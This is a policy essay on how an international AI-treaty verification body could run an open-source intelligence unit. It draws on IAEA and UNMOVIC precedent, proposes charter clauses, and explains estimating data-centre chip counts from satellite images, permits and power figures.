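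Images can also replace visits for a short time. On the afternoon of 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident, the safeguards department began collecting images to assess the damage at Japan's nuclear sites. It received and analysed new images daily and had acquired 157 by the end of May, 130 of them donated through a service for crises. A verification body could not expect such donations in an ordinary dispute about compliance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when inspectors had trouble travelling, the IAEA used daily images from Planet to help monitor selected places. Lafitte and colleagues explain that analysts compared these with sharper images to avoid misreading them.

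The UN's inspectors in Iraq also became less dependent on governments. UNMOVIC (2004), the commission that took over the search for Iraq's banned weapons, reported that it had once relied heavily on member states for both images and their interpretation. Commercial images had made it more self-reliant and flexible, and they arrived on time. Their resolution had also improved, from 10 metres in 1991 to 60 centimetres.

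The IAEA already knew where to look in the North Korean, Japanese and pandemic cases, and when it watched the tunnel entrance at Isfahan in 2026. These cases therefore show that satellite images are good for monitoring known places, but they provide little evidence about how often images reveal unknown ones.

Identifying a new site is harder, because buildings with very different purposes can look alike from above. Pabian describes a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that was really a cotton mill, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like part of a nuclear reactor but belonged to a hotel. In a case Andersson invented, analysts find two large building complexes and an airstrip in a remote province but cannot tell what the site is, so the IAEA asks the state for information and orders sharper images. A large computing hall would also be hard to identify, because many ordinary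 industrial buildings have the same shape.

### Why new sensors became a priority

The IAEA's top priorities for 2026 include, under remote sensing, being able to use new kinds of satellite data to improve detection and make safeguards more resilient. The priority covers radar, thermal infrared, multispectral and hyperspectral data, which can all reveal things that an ordinary photograph does not.

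Radar satellites send out microwaves and measure what bounces back, so they work at night and through cloud. Analysts can compare two radar images taken from almost the same position to detect small disturbances, for example in a yard where workers have moved containers. They can also use a related method to measure the ground rising or sinking by a few centimetres, which may be a sign of underground digging. Lafitte and colleagues report that the IAEA's use of radar had grown significantly by 2021. But radar images contain distortions that only an experienced analyst can interpret, and a change in brightness often shows only that something has happened, so analysts need an ordinary image to find out what.

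Thermal sensors measure heat, which Lafitte and colleagues call the most relevant indicator of industrial activity. These sensors can help show whether a finished plant is running, which would also matter for data centres. In 2021 the available thermal images were sharp enough only for large industrial facilities, although several companies were promising sharper ones.

Multispectral sensors record light in roughly five to ten broad bands, and hyperspectral sensors in hundreds of narrow ones. Different materials reflect each band differently, so analysts can learn about the minerals at a mine, the waste beside it or the water in a pond. Hyperspectral sensors capture less spatial detail because each narrow band collects little light.

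Many of these satellites are already in orbit, and the harder part for the IAEA is using their images. Lafitte and colleagues warned in 2021 that the growing flow of images was more than the agency could afford or manage with its existing resources and computer systems. They expected analysts to stop examining every image in full and focus on the most important places. They suggested that machine learning could pick out the most relevant images and flag changes, and that the IAEA would have to look into cloud computing to make this possible. Cloud computing could raise the same security problem that Andersson saw with image suppliers, because an outside company might learn which places the agency was studying.

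Concentrating on chosen places also makes chance discoveries less likely. IAEA analysts used to look at a much larger area than the site they had been asked about, and they often found related activities nearby that nobody had told them to look for. Lafitte and colleagues regard these discoveries as a key benefit of the traditional method and want the IAEA to develop a way to keep making them. An AI verification body could do so by setting aside part of each analyst's week to examine the areas around known sites, where a state might put an undeclared computing hall so that it could share a declared hall's power lines and staff.

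## What should the unit be allowed and required to do?

An AI verification body may not need an open-source unit if only the United States and China sign the agreement. Each already has satellites and intelligence services to watch the other, and neither is likely to defer to a small shared team. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives special consideration to the two countries' own efforts to verify compliance.

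Past arms control followed the same pattern. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined who did the checking in 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and in 53% of multilateral ones. A body established by the treaty did the work in 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside body did it in 21%. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate.

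In the same data, international bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, in which one side suspects the other of cheating. This is an argument for using an international body, but the numbers are small, and one treaty can contribute several mechanisms, so a few negotiations may account for much of the pattern. The data also record what negotiators chose, which may not be what worked best.

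The case for a unit is stronger once other countries join. Suppose Washington tells Indonesia that China is hiding a data centre and asks it to support sanctions. Indonesia cannot check a secret satellite image, but its officials can read a published tender, look up the company and compare two commercial images. The unit would also help inspectors prepare for visits.

A purely bilateral agreement could therefore do without the unit, but an agreement should have one if it has its own inspectorate and includes members that cannot check the great powers themselves. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to grow from two states to as many as possible, so it would make sense to write the unit's charter at the start, even if the analysts are hired later. The IAEA's experience suggests that its terms are harder to settle once the work is under way.

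### The IAEA's dispute over outside information

The IAEA's safeguards agreements give it the authority to look beyond what states declare, and its board confirmed that authority in the early 1990s in decisions on countries such as South Africa, Romania and North Korea. Few states objected until the agency began to extend its "state-level concept". Under the older method, how often inspectors visited a facility depended largely on the type and quantity of nuclear material there. Under the state-level concept, the IAEA uses all the relevant information it has to assess a state's nuclear activities as a whole, and adjusts its inspections accordingly.

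Rockwood, a former senior lawyer at the IAEA, writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the first serious challenge to the concept came in 2012. Russia led it, and other states shared some of its concerns. They feared that the agency would make political judgements about states, asked what counted as relevant information, and questioned whether its staff could apply the concept without formal approval from member states. Rockwood found Russia's role surprising because Russia has nuclear weapons and so is not subject to the comprehensive inspections in question.

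Much of the argument was about third-party information, meaning information that a state, organisation or private person volunteers about another state. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), Russia in particular asked whether using it would make safeguards biased. The Russian ambassador Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, said that the right to use all available information was not a "blank check". He warned that intelligence services might use the IAEA to test their own reports. He wanted the agency to disclose the origin of all information, including open-source information, except its own inspection data, and to defend that information in an open discussion before the board. Accused states would have the right to defend themselves publicly.

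Russia had proposed a narrower version of this rule a month earlier at the General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members. It would have applied only where the agency suspected undeclared activities in a state that had no additional protocol and was not cooperating. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015), Belarus saw the logic of Russia's proposals and Argentina thought they might be helpful. Australia and Spain refused to go beyond the assurances the agency had already given, and the United States objected specifically to the rule on describing sources.

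Some critics went further, accepting that the IAEA could follow up a sign of undeclared activity but denying that it could look for one. Rockwood calls this disingenuous, since an inspectorate that doesn't look is unlikely to find anything. She was defending a legal position she had helped to build, but it is hard to see how an agency could check for undeclared sites under the critics' rule.

The two sides settled on the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which followed six technical meetings with member states. The agency promised in it that the state-level concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not change the types of information the agency used. Third-party information was "a very small part" of the total, and the agency admitted that some of it had turned out not to be credible. Qualified staff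 would check every item before anyone used it, and any follow-up would begin with the state concerned. The board took note of the document, neither approving nor disapproving it. The General Conference then stressed the document's main assurances in a resolution that all members accepted.

Russia got written assurances and regular reports, and the IAEA kept its right to use outside information without having to defend each source before the board. The compromise still held in 2024, when the General Conference's safeguards resolution cited the 2014 document and repeated that the IAEA would use such information only for safeguards. But members have to agree on these resolutions every year. In September 2026 they failed to agree on any of the five traditional ones, including the one on safeguards, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*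 (2026), which quotes Russia's mission in Vienna. The 2014 document does not lapse as a result, but an AI body would be safer with its rules on information in the founding agreement.

An AI body also could not reassure states the way the IAEA did. The IAEA was receiving about 700,000 entries a year in states' nuclear accounts, so it could truthfully say that most of its information came from states and inspections. A new AI inspectorate would have only a short register of chip clusters and few inspection reports. It would rely more on open-source findings, so states would have more reason to ask how the unit reached them.

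### Intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq after the Gulf War, had much closer ties to governments. One of its officials recalled that supporting governments had provided most of its staff (Krasno, 2001, *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*). Governments also supplied intelligence. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, said in a 2000 interview that he had the impression this intelligence had come in through many "inlets" and that different groups had handled it (Scoblic and Rice, *Anticipating Inspections*).

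In January 1999, UNSCOM was accused of improper cooperation with US intelligence officials, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*. Iraq was already refusing to let the inspectors return after American and British air strikes the month before. Russia, China and France insisted on a new agency, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The spying allegations were therefore only one cause of UNSCOM's collapse, but they gave its opponents an argument unrelated to whether Iraq still had banned weapons.

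Under Blix's plan for UNMOVIC, which the Security Council approved in April 2000, governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would get nothing in return. UNMOVIC could discuss a report with the supplier to clarify it, and could describe what it wanted to know. Blix told Scoblic and Rice that one specialist would receive all intelligence and assess it critically, and that only this specialist and Blix would be allowed to see it. The supplier would decide whether inspectors could use it. UNMOVIC would stay within its mandate, so it would not look for Saddam Hussein or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns. Its staff were UN employees, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*.

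The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, criticized these rules, calling it shortsighted to cut off the flow of information to governments. It argued that controlled two-way sharing had been critical to many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s, because governments could give useful feedback on what inspectors had found. The stricter rules also did not reassure every government that supplied intelligence. The Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation, records that the United States was later concerned about UNMOVIC inspectors handling sensitive intelligence on countries outside Iraq.

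An open-source unit can avoid some of this trade-off, because it can ask a university or several governments for a second opinion on a tender. All intelligence should still go to a separate custodian, as at UNMOVIC, because a government that supplies it directly to the unit can steer the unit's search. Suppose a government tips off the unit about a building, and an analyst then finds a public permit for it. The permit is real evidence, but the government chose where the analyst looked, and may have kept quiet about similar buildings in friendly countries. If the supplier agrees, the custodian could pass the unit a place or company name to check, and the unit would record that the search began with a tip.

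### The information article in the draft treaty

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a version of the superintelligence treaty in which Article X covers the handling of information. The article includes an Information Consolidation division whose analysis can prompt a challenge inspection. Under the treaty, states must use their national technical means (their own satellites and other remote sensors) to check compliance, and must not interfere with other states' means.

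In this version, a majority of the council must approve the inspection, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus. With two members, the rules have the same effect, because one of two votes is not a majority. If the council grew to five, the majority rule would let the other members approve an inspection in the United States or China over that state's objection.

Article X is stricter about protecting secrets than about testing evidence. It requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection but contains no procedure for deciding what is credible. The inspected state must approve the members of the inspection team, but Article X gives it no right to see the evidence beforehand. UNMOVIC had an explicit ban on passing information back to the governments that supplied it, but Article X does not. The division also has no stated duty to search for anything itself.

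The rule against concealment also has a gap. It bars states from deliberately hiding things from one another's national technical means, but a state could close its company register to foreigners without breaking it. The unit would lose a source, and the state could call the change a matter of privacy or security.

### Clauses for a charter

The model wordings below are proposals, meant as starting points for negotiators.

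The clause on sources has to define what is public. Leaked files are a hard case because the unit could miss information already in the newspapers if it ignores them, but a state could plant a forgery if the unit relies on them. It is also unclear whose law decides what the unit may obtain, which matters because a state could make it illegal to give the unit any information. The law of the country where the unit has its headquarters is a workable test, although it would not protect a researcher working in a state that had passed such a ban.

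> The unit may use information that any person can lawfully obtain at the body's seat, free or for a fee. It shall not use false identities or break into computers. It may treat published leaks as leads but shall not base a finding on them alone. No party shall restrict public records in order to hinder the unit.

Analysts could obey the law and still use poor judgement, for example by naming a junior engineer whose online profile revealed a site. *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, proposes a code of ethics that verification organisations could use for such decisions.

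Whoever sets the unit's tasks can steer its results. A state that can send the unit unlimited questions about a rival can take up all its time without altering any of its findings. Blix took the view that no single member of the Security Council could instruct UNMOVIC to go beyond its mandate. An AI body needs a similar rule for requests that are within its mandate but one-sided.

> The Director-General, the Executive Council and the head of inspections may ask the unit questions about compliance with this agreement. A party may do so only through the Director-General. The unit shall record who asked each question, and its head shall decide the order of work.

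The unit's right to search without being asked needs to be explicit, because critics of the IAEA disputed that agency's right to do so. These searches also need protected time, or inspectors' requests will crowd them out. The share of time given below is only an illustration.

> The unit may look for signs of undeclared activity in any party, without a request or prior suspicion. It shall spend at least one-fifth of its analysts' time on such searches.

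The unit's routine products, such as state files and briefings for inspectors, could follow the IAEA's and should cause less dispute. The Director-General would also need a prompt note on any serious discrepancy, and states are more likely to disagree about who else may read it. The council's members will want to be the first to see it, and perhaps the only ones. But if other states never receive the evidence, the unit won't help the countries that most need it. Those countries need only the finding and the public records behind it, not the confidential declaration.

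> The Director-General shall send the unit's findings on possible undeclared activity to the Executive Council. After the state concerned has had its chance to answer, all parties shall receive each finding and the public evidence for it.

Russia's demands at the IAEA are most useful for giving states that chance to answer. A rule that the body must disclose its sources and defend them before member states could drive away intelligence suppliers, but it would harm an open-source unit much less. The unit can show a state the tender, the company filing and, if the supplier's licence allows, the satellite image. It should keep its search terms and list of monitored websites private. The five days that Scher and colleagues allow for answering another member's concern would be enough for a first reply.

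> The state concerned shall receive the evidence and have five days to answer. The unit shall attach the full answer to its finding. If the Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, the state shall receive the evidence when the inspectors arrive.

The exception matters because a state with five days' warning might move the chips. The council should still hear the state's answer before deciding that anyone has broken the agreement.

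Findings sent to every member state can still be kept from the public. Publishing every finding would let outside experts catch mistakes, but it could also damage a company over a hall that turns out to have broken no rules. The council could reasonably decide whether to publish individual findings. The unit should be able to publish its annual account of its own work without the council's permission, because otherwise the United States or China could block evidence that the unit was paying too little attention to one of them.

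> Each year, the unit shall publish an outline of its methods, the hours it spent on each party and the outcomes of its leads, without naming the states concerned. It shall publish a finding about a named state only if the Executive Council agrees.

The clause requiring equal coverage is the hardest to write. The IAEA promises consistent treatment for states with the same type of safeguards agreement, but the nuclear-weapon states have a different, more limited type. An AI body that made such an exception for the United States and China would be ignoring the two centres of frontier AI development, so it would have to cover both from the first day, even though they run the council.

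Equal effort would still produce unequal results. Blix observed in the UN's *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* that free media make a nuclear programme hard to hide in an open society, and that safeguards worked less well in closed ones. An AI unit might similarly find thirty unexplained buildings in the United States and three in China only because American counties publish more permits. Comparing those totals would mislead readers, so each file should list the records the analysts could not get.

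The unit also needs a fair way to divide its time, because a state with one small data centre does not need a full-time analyst. The IAEA adjusts its work to six factors, including a state's cooperation and the agency's past experience there. Berdennikov objected that these two factors depended on the agency's own opinion. An AI unit could avoid this objection by basing routine coverage on physical measures and considering cooperation only when it follows up a particular lead.

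> The unit shall examine every party, including members of the Executive Council, using the same written questions. It shall divide its routine effort among parties according to their estimated computing capacity, chip production and data-centre power supply. Each file shall list the important records the unit could not obtain.

Estimated capacity is better than declared capacity here, because a state could otherwise reduce the scrutiny it faces by declaring less.

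### Where the unit should sit

The unit has to be inside the body to compare public records with confidential declarations, but it should not report to the head of inspections. Inspectors who have just approved a site may not welcome evidence suggesting that they missed a nearby building, and they also depend on the state's cooperation for their next visit.

The IAEA only partly separates the two jobs. Its information division is separate from its operations divisions, but a country officer from operations leads each state's evaluation, and that officer's division director clears the report. A departmental committee and a quality-control section then review it. This arrangement keeps people who know the sites involved in the analysis. It also gives operations the first chance to soften an awkward finding, though the later reviews may catch this.

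An AI body could put the unit in the Information Consolidation division, next to the staff who handle declarations but separate from the custodian of intelligence. The head of the unit would rank equally with the head of inspections and report directly to the Director-General. Inspectors could read a draft finding, correct its facts and attach a written disagreement, but could not change its conclusion. They should also meet the analysts before and after each visit, because analysts who never talk to inspectors will repeat mistakes that a visit could have corrected.

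Keeping the unit independent of member states is harder because they choose the Director-General and approve the budget. Staff can promise to take no instructions from governments, as the IAEA's statute requires, but a Director-General who wants to avoid a dispute with the United States or China could still withhold a finding without explanation. The charter should therefore let the Director-General withhold a finding only by giving a written reason, and require the unit to keep a numbered list of everything it submits.

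A small outside panel could read that list every three months. UNMOVIC had a similar body, the College of Commissioners, whose diplomats and disarmament experts Blix had to consult on his written reports to the Security Council. Most members of an AI panel should come from countries other than the United States and China. The panel could not rewrite a finding, but it could tell all the parties that one had been held back and ask the Director-General why.

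## What tools would the unit need?

In the invented case described earlier, an analyst happens upon a county's tender for a computing hall with a 40-megawatt power supply. Local governments, companies and universities publish far more than a small team can read, so a real unit would need software to find such tenders and flag them for an analyst. The unit would then need a way to estimate what the hall could hold without revealing to the state which building it was examining.

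### From a web page to a checked record

The first program visits a list of websites on a schedule and saves whatever is new. It should keep each page exactly as it appeared, with the address, the time and a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. A fixed list misses sites that nobody thought to add, so analysts also search by keyword. IAEA analysts searching for scientific papers still depend on a paper containing the exact terms, according to Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A search for "data centre" would likewise miss a tender for a "smart industry base". Software that compares documents by meaning can find some of the documents that keyword searches miss.

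The software should next group duplicates and show them as one entry. If eight trade websites repost the county's notice, the database has nine items but only one source, and an analyst in a hurry may take them for nine confirmations. The software should still keep every copy, because a near-copy can be the most important document in the group. For example, a second version of the tender might be identical except that the power supply has risen from 40 to 60 megawatts.

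The software then translates the text and keeps the original beside it. (The next section covers Chinese.) Mistranslating 40 megawatts as 4 could cause the unit to drop a lead, because a 4-megawatt hall attracts much less interest. A simple program can compare the numbers in the two texts and flag any that differ.

Matching names is harder, because the same buyer may appear under its own name in the tender, its parent company's name in the land register and an abbreviation in a job advertisement. If the software treats these as three companies, it splits the evidence across three files, none of which looks significant. It can also mistake two companies for one and attribute another company's purchases to an innocent firm, which would do more damage in front of the Executive Council. The software should therefore match on registration numbers and addresses where it can, and an analyst should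 confirm any match that a note relies on. Sites need the same care, because a project may have a working title, a street address and map coordinates that no single document connects.

Tagging and ranking could follow OSIS, with tags for the country, company, site, hardware and kind of trace. An AI body would also want the ranking to use the state's register, so that a 40-megawatt hall that matches nothing in it gets attention before a 200-megawatt campus that the state has declared. The register is confidential, so this part of the ranking has to run on a closed network, after the public material has been transferred there.

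Once an analyst has approved the item, the database stores it with a record of where the page came from, which program translated it, and who changed a tag and when. A colleague can use the record to trace any sentence in a finding back to the saved page. The unit would need this record to give a state the evidence for a finding, as the model charter requires. If a translation program turns out to be faulty, staff can also use the record to find every item it translated.

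### How feasible is an "OSIS for AI"?

The public database that Krawec proposes would carry out most of these steps publicly. She assessed 24 of the IAEA's verification tools for use in AI, considering how complex each would be to build, whether several countries would need to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it would take a year or decades. She rated the database highly feasible because its builders would not need anyone's permission. She rated a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware low on feasibility because it would require a body with the power to demand one.

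Her rating is fair by those criteria. OSIS shows that the software can be built, and the research group Epoch AI already publishes a database of large AI data centres, which is part of what Krawec has in mind.

The tools used in nuclear analysis carry over to AI better than the keywords and categories do. Few organisations have a reason to write about uranium centrifuges, so searching for that term alone removes most of the irrelevant material, but "server", "cooling" and "substation" are common in ordinary business documents. The nuclear fuel cycle also has settled stages, and the IAEA has tried out software that sorts documents by stage. AI has no equally stable scheme, and its vocabulary changes quickly. A list of chip names from 2024 would probably lack the Ascend 950, which Huawei plans to install in its next building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

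A ranking model also has to learn from examples that people have already judged, and an AI verification body would start with none. Parada and colleagues say that suitable training data is difficult to produce even for nuclear safeguards. The unit's analysts would have to spend their first months labelling items by hand, including many uninteresting ones, before the ranking was very useful.

Krawec accepts that coverage would be "unavoidably incomplete". The benefits she expects are a better general picture, evidence of how companies release models, and reports of incidents, all of which would be useful even with gaps. But a single gap could defeat a search for an undeclared site, because the missing item may be the only one that matters. Her rating therefore suits a reference library but is too optimistic for a tool meant to detect violations.

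If the database is public, a state could read it to learn which of its sites outsiders had noticed. But the inspectorate could copy the entire database onto its closed network without revealing which entries interested it. The inspectorate would have to mark the leaked documents among Krawec's sources, because the model charter lets the unit use leaks only as leads.

### What images show of a data centre

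From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, a large building with a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses three features to tell them apart. Cooling equipment appears as boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators stand in rows along the building, and a substation connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published in 2026, adds that a building with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. Free images with a resolution of 10 metres can show cleared land and new roofs, but analysts need images of 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on a cooling unit.

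Ordinary optical images are most useful during construction. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image taken 18 days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have neared completion only around August, so the announcement was premature unless the company meant something else by it. Khazna also first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase. An inspectorate would see many announcements like this, and the explanation would more often be a company exaggerating its progress than a state hiding something.

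Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the floor layout, which may let analysts estimate how many rows of server racks the hall will hold. Because this stage lasts only a few months, a unit could routinely order images of every large hall during it and keep them in case questions arise later.

Equipment outside a data centre can be easy to count from above. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, showed 35 gas turbines in spring 2025, though the company had been offered permits for only 15. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Analysts also saw a third substation about the same size as one with a planned capacity of 150 megawatts, and inferred that it would supply about as much power. The local utility's figures later supported that estimate.

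The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centres in the first place, and Epoch AI often starts its searches from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an existing database. After a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched images of the relevant county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio, which gives some support for setting aside time to look around known sites.

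Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its staff concentrate on large, mostly American sites and don't try to list everything, so this figure is not a detection rate. But hardly any of the companies were hiding their sites, which made the sites easier to find.

Radar would help the unit follow construction in cloudy regions, where optical satellites may go weeks without a clear view. Neither kind of satellite can see inside a hall, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that neither can directly detect a working data centre on the seabed. But radar can help identify ships that have switched off their tracking transponders, so analysts could look for the vessels that install and service such a site.

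Thermal images come closest to showing whether a finished building is in use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls them "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres, because computing hardware gives off so much heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest a more specific sign: a data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because the chips never stop. The sensors have improved since the IAEA's 2021 survey. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists expects that to be enough to show useful details of buildings and equipment.

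### Why images alone may not identify AI

Scher and Thiergart write that satellite information is "unlikely to differentiate AI vs. non-AI data centers". A data centre that runs a bank's servers also has generators, a substation and a warm roof. In 2024, when they wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use, so most sites a search found would have been irrelevant. They grant that AI chips may need distinctive cooling, but some chips at the time could be air-cooled, and they expected that a determined state could disguise the difference.

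They worry more that large clusters could be split up and housed in existing data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. A state could put 5,000 chips in each of 20 existing buildings and link all 100,000 for a single training run, without building anything new for a satellite to photograph.

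States have disguised power supplies before. Pabian describes how Iraq buried about the last 1.5 kilometres of the high-voltage line to a secret enrichment plant, and how Iran enclosed a substation at Natanz in a building made to look like a workshop. An enclosed substation would be less conspicuous at a Chinese data centre, because substations in China often stand inside plain rectangular buildings.

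Newer chips weaken part of Scher and Thiergart's argument. Modern AI servers tend to pack more than ten times as much power into a given space as the industry average, and that much heat is difficult to remove without large outdoor equipment. Even so, Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. A lack of visible cooling equipment is therefore weak evidence that a building contains no AI chips, although Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips get hotter.

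### From megawatts to chips

Once the unit suspects a hall is for AI, it can estimate the number of chips from the power supply. Suppose a permit shows that a site has a total capacity of 100 megawatts. Some of this power goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. The overhead factor is the total power divided by the power for computing, so a factor of 1.25 leaves 80 megawatts for the computers. (Epoch AI normally assumes a factor of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, which would leave 83 or 71 megawatts.) If each AI chip needs 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server around it, the site can run 50,000 chips.

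The power per chip is uncertain. At 1.3 kilowatts, about the figure Scher and Thiergart give for an H100, there could be roughly 61,500 chips, and at 2 kilowatts only 40,000. This range is fairly narrow, but the analyst also needs to know the type of chip to work out how much computing they can do. Analysts usually convert to "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would give the same performance. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 times that of an H100, and Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5 times.

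| Power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents if they are 910Cs | H100-equivalents if they are B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 kW | 61,500 | 47,000 | 154,000 |
| 1.6 kW | 50,000 | 38,000 | 125,000 |
| 2.0 kW | 40,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |

The highest figure for computing capacity is five times the lowest. Some of these combinations are unrealistic because faster chips usually draw more power, but even in the middle row the highest figure is more than three times the lowest.

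If there is no permit, analysts can estimate the computers' power from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI built a model for this from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, measures it and counts its fans, and the model estimates how much heat the unit can remove. The analyst then multiplies that figure by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the computers' power. For seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied.

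Estimates are not always so accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the 80 megawatts in the illustration came from this model, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 57 and 112 megawatts, which at 1.6 kilowatts per chip means 36,000 to 70,000 chips. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because its staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

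The best protection against a wrong estimate is to estimate the same number in a second way. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some based on reported power capacity and others on Epoch's cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

The width of these ranges determines what an inspectorate can conclude. If an agreement required states to register any cluster above 16 H100s, even the lowest estimate in the table would be far over the limit, and the unit could say with confidence that a fully equipped hall should be on the register. If the state had declared 10,000 chips at this site, the unit would have good grounds to question the declaration. But if the state had declared 45,000 and installed 50,000, the unit would not notice, because the difference is well within the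 margin of error. Only inspectors could find the 5,000 undeclared chips, which would be enough for one of the small clusters that worry Scher and Thiergart.

### The estimate for Huawei's Horinger site

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In commercial images, Cottier and Bye saw many cooling towers on the roofs in the west and south zones but very few in the north, so they concluded that the north zone probably had no powerful AI chips. This is a useful reply to Scher and Thiergart, since the images separated likely AI buildings from others that otherwise looked the same. But Huawei was not trying to hide the difference, and its own documents describe servers at the campus designed mainly for training and running large models.

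The cooling model gave 286 megawatts of computing power for four finished buildings. To find out which were in use, the analysts looked for water vapour above the towers and for coloured "ghosts" on the fans, which indicate that the blades were turning when the satellite passed. Three buildings showed these signs.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, gives lower figures of 170 megawatts for the three working buildings and 216 once the fourth opens. They appear to be lower because some racks are still empty. Epoch AI multiplies a building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use, and 76% of 286 megawatts is about 217. That percentage is for the whole Horinger development area, not just Huawei's buildings, and satellite images can't verify it.

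Images also could not show what type of chip was inside. Cottier and Bye inferred it from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

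The figures are at least consistent. Dividing 170 megawatts by 113,000 chips gives 1.5 kilowatts per chip, close to the middle value in the illustration above. The interval would narrow considerably if China declared the type of chip and the share of racks in use, which an inspectorate would otherwise have to infer. Inspectors could check both on a single visit.

### Which jobs AI can take over

AI already does some of this work. Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for permits in local government databases, though its staff still do some searches by hand. Besides the ranking and tagging in OSIS, Schneeweiss and colleagues describe machine-learning tools at the IAEA that look for changes between satellite images. They report that these and similar tools have improved the collection and review of information. Automatic detection of data centres is less advanced. The Federation of American Scientists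 calls it "primarily conceptual", because it would need a great many training images and because data centres look much like other industrial buildings.

Detection is even harder because AI data centres are rare. Suppose a region has 20,000 large industrial roofs and 20 of them cover AI data centres. A program that finds 90% of the data centres and wrongly flags only 1% of the other buildings would flag 18 data centres and about 200 other buildings, so more than nine out of ten alarms would be false. The program could still save time by narrowing the search from 20,000 roofs to about 218, but an alarm should not be treated as a finding.

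Language models can produce false answers that sound right. Parada and colleagues suggest reducing this problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages in a database of documents and gives them to the model to answer from. The analyst can see these passages and check the answer against them. The model can still misread a passage or answer from the wrong one.

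The unit should build its own test for each job, because general test scores would be a poor guide to how well a tool handles scanned tenders and company filings from many countries. Staff could test search by choosing 100 permits they have already located and counting how many an AI agent finds. A bilingual reader would check every name, number and date in the test translations, since errors in these do the most damage. Document-reading software would have to extract the buyer, the address and the power supply from poor scans. Image software would have to count cooling units at sites where a permit gives the correct number.

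The test material must not include data used to develop the software. Epoch AI's cooling model, for example, made predictions that were between 77% and 118% of independent reference values where these were available, but its developers had adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors. The model may be less accurate on unfamiliar designs, such as those that Chinese companies will build around their next chips.

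Checking what the software rejects takes more effort than it might seem. If an analyst reads 300 randomly chosen rejects and finds nothing useful, the unit can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejects matter. At the IAEA's rate of collection, 1% would still be more than 3,800 items a day. Hidden test items are more informative. If staff add 100 items they know are relevant to the incoming material and the software forwards 90 of them, its true miss rate is probably between 5% and 18%. The unit should repeat the test after every update and test each language separately, because a good average can hide a poor result in one language.

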